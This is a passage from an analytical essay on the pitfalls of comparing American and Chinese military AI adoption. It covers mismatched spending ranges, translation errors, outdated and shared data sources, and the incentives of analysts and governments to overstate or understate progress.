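| AI only | 1.2 to 3.4 times |
| AI plus unmanned and autonomous systems | 0.3 to 1.1 times |

The wider American figure is the fairer comparison because the Chinese contracts include many drones. Using the narrower one produces a large Chinese lead from the same data. The South China Morning Post presented the estimate as one about research in its headline, *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, although the study was mainly about purchases.

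The lower end of the Chinese range is an estimate of equipment spending in 2020, while the upper end comes from an older CSET ceiling for defence-related AI research in 2018. The two figures don't make a sensible range because they cover different activities in different years. If both were accurate for the same year, one would have to add them together.

Converting Chinese spending into dollars at market exchange rates also understates it, because a dollar converted into yuan usually buys more in China than it would in the United States, particularly engineers' time. The size of the adjustment needed for military software is unknown.

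Translation can make estimates of Chinese adoption too high or too low. The Chinese word for "intelligent" appears in the names of many ordinary products, and Fedasiuk and colleagues note that Chinese engineers often mix up the terms for unmanned and autonomous systems. A translator who renders all of these terms as "AI" will overstate adoption, while one who doesn't recognize a unit's jargon may miss a real AI project. The overall direction of the error is unknown, though the popularity of "intelligent" as a label suggests that overstatement is more common.

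English-language sources have similar problems. The Pentagon's definition of AI is broad enough to include decades-old autopilots. Dotterrer's article describes a "commanding lead" in infrastructure, which has been misread as a lead for the armed forces even though no translation was involved.

### Old records and shared sources

The main CSET collections of Chinese contracts and requests end in December 2024, while American user numbers run to August 2026. Because the field moves fast, old records make both countries look less advanced than they are. Having older figures for one country than for the other distorts the comparison more, and the Chinese figures are usually older.

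Suppose an analyst has this year's count for the invented country A, 100 systems, but only a two-year-old count for B, 40 systems. If B has added 30 systems a year since then, the two countries are now level at 100, but from these counts B would seem to be three years behind.

Dotterrer's figures on talent are older still. They show that the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. That trend could have sped up, slowed or reversed in the four years since.

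Many analysts also rely on the same few datasets. CSET researchers based a study, a magazine article and McFaul and Bresnick's case for chip controls on the same set of PLA requests. Journalists then summarized the article, and Military Times interviewed Bresnick. Someone who read all five might think they independently confirmed the PLA's rapid progress, when they all came from one group's interpretation of those requests. Saalman's survey of AI in nuclear forces likewise took nearly all its examples of Chinese purchases from CSET's 2020 records.

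The gap between models is a less obvious case. Dotterrer and Scharre both write that open-weight models trail the best ones by three months. Scharre attributes the figure to an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and Dotterrer probably used the same one. That estimate covers open-weight models from any country. For Chinese models, The Cipher Brief cites a broader Epoch AI estimate of about seven months. It also quotes a security specialist who warns that China has unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

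Sharing a dataset spreads any errors it has and makes people more confident than they should be, but it doesn't push estimates in any particular direction. An independent collection of tenders would remedy this, though a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with people who have used the PLA's systems, would be better.

### Who gains from a high or a low estimate

American analysts who want reform have a reason to stress Chinese speed. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul want the Pentagon to buy faster, and Scharre wants more cheap drones and tighter chip controls. Dotterrer was in the first class of an Army programme that trains officers in AI, and complains that its graduates do badly in promotions. They may all have reached these views from the evidence, and Dotterrer's background also means he knows more than most about how the Army adopts AI.

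Warnings about a rival's progress can change the pace of adoption that analysts are trying to measure. Bresnick told The Star that Pentagon worries about Chinese manufacturing were influencing its new initiatives. Qi describes the same process from the Chinese side, with each country seeing the other's deployments as pressure and spending more to catch up. An exaggerated estimate of Chinese progress could therefore speed up American adoption, and news of that could speed up China's.

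Other writers are more reassuring. The retired admiral Dennis Blair argued in June 2026 that China can't conquer Taiwan and that trends in military technology favour the island, according to Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity*. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, replied that such accounts treat future American and allied improvements as if they already existed, and pay little attention to China's. Neither writer focused mainly on AI, but analysts comparing military AI can easily make the same error. For example, they might count the Pentagon's planned 300,000 drones as part of its strength but leave out Chinese drones that are still on order.

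Shugart also argues that a military balance has to count both sides. The US Air Force has built 22 hardened aircraft shelters at its bases in the region over the past decade or so, but China built more than 400. Likewise, the growth of GenAI.mil to 1.7 million users can't show that the United States is pulling ahead, because there is no Chinese figure to compare it with.

China's government has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress in military AI. Showing impressive drone swarms on television may deter an enemy and please audiences at home. Understatement could weaken the American case for chip controls and avoid provoking a faster Pentagon programme. Yi describes China's official position on military AI as considerably more cautious than Western coverage assumes. That caution might reflect real weakness or hide strength, and official statements alone are not enough to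 tell which.
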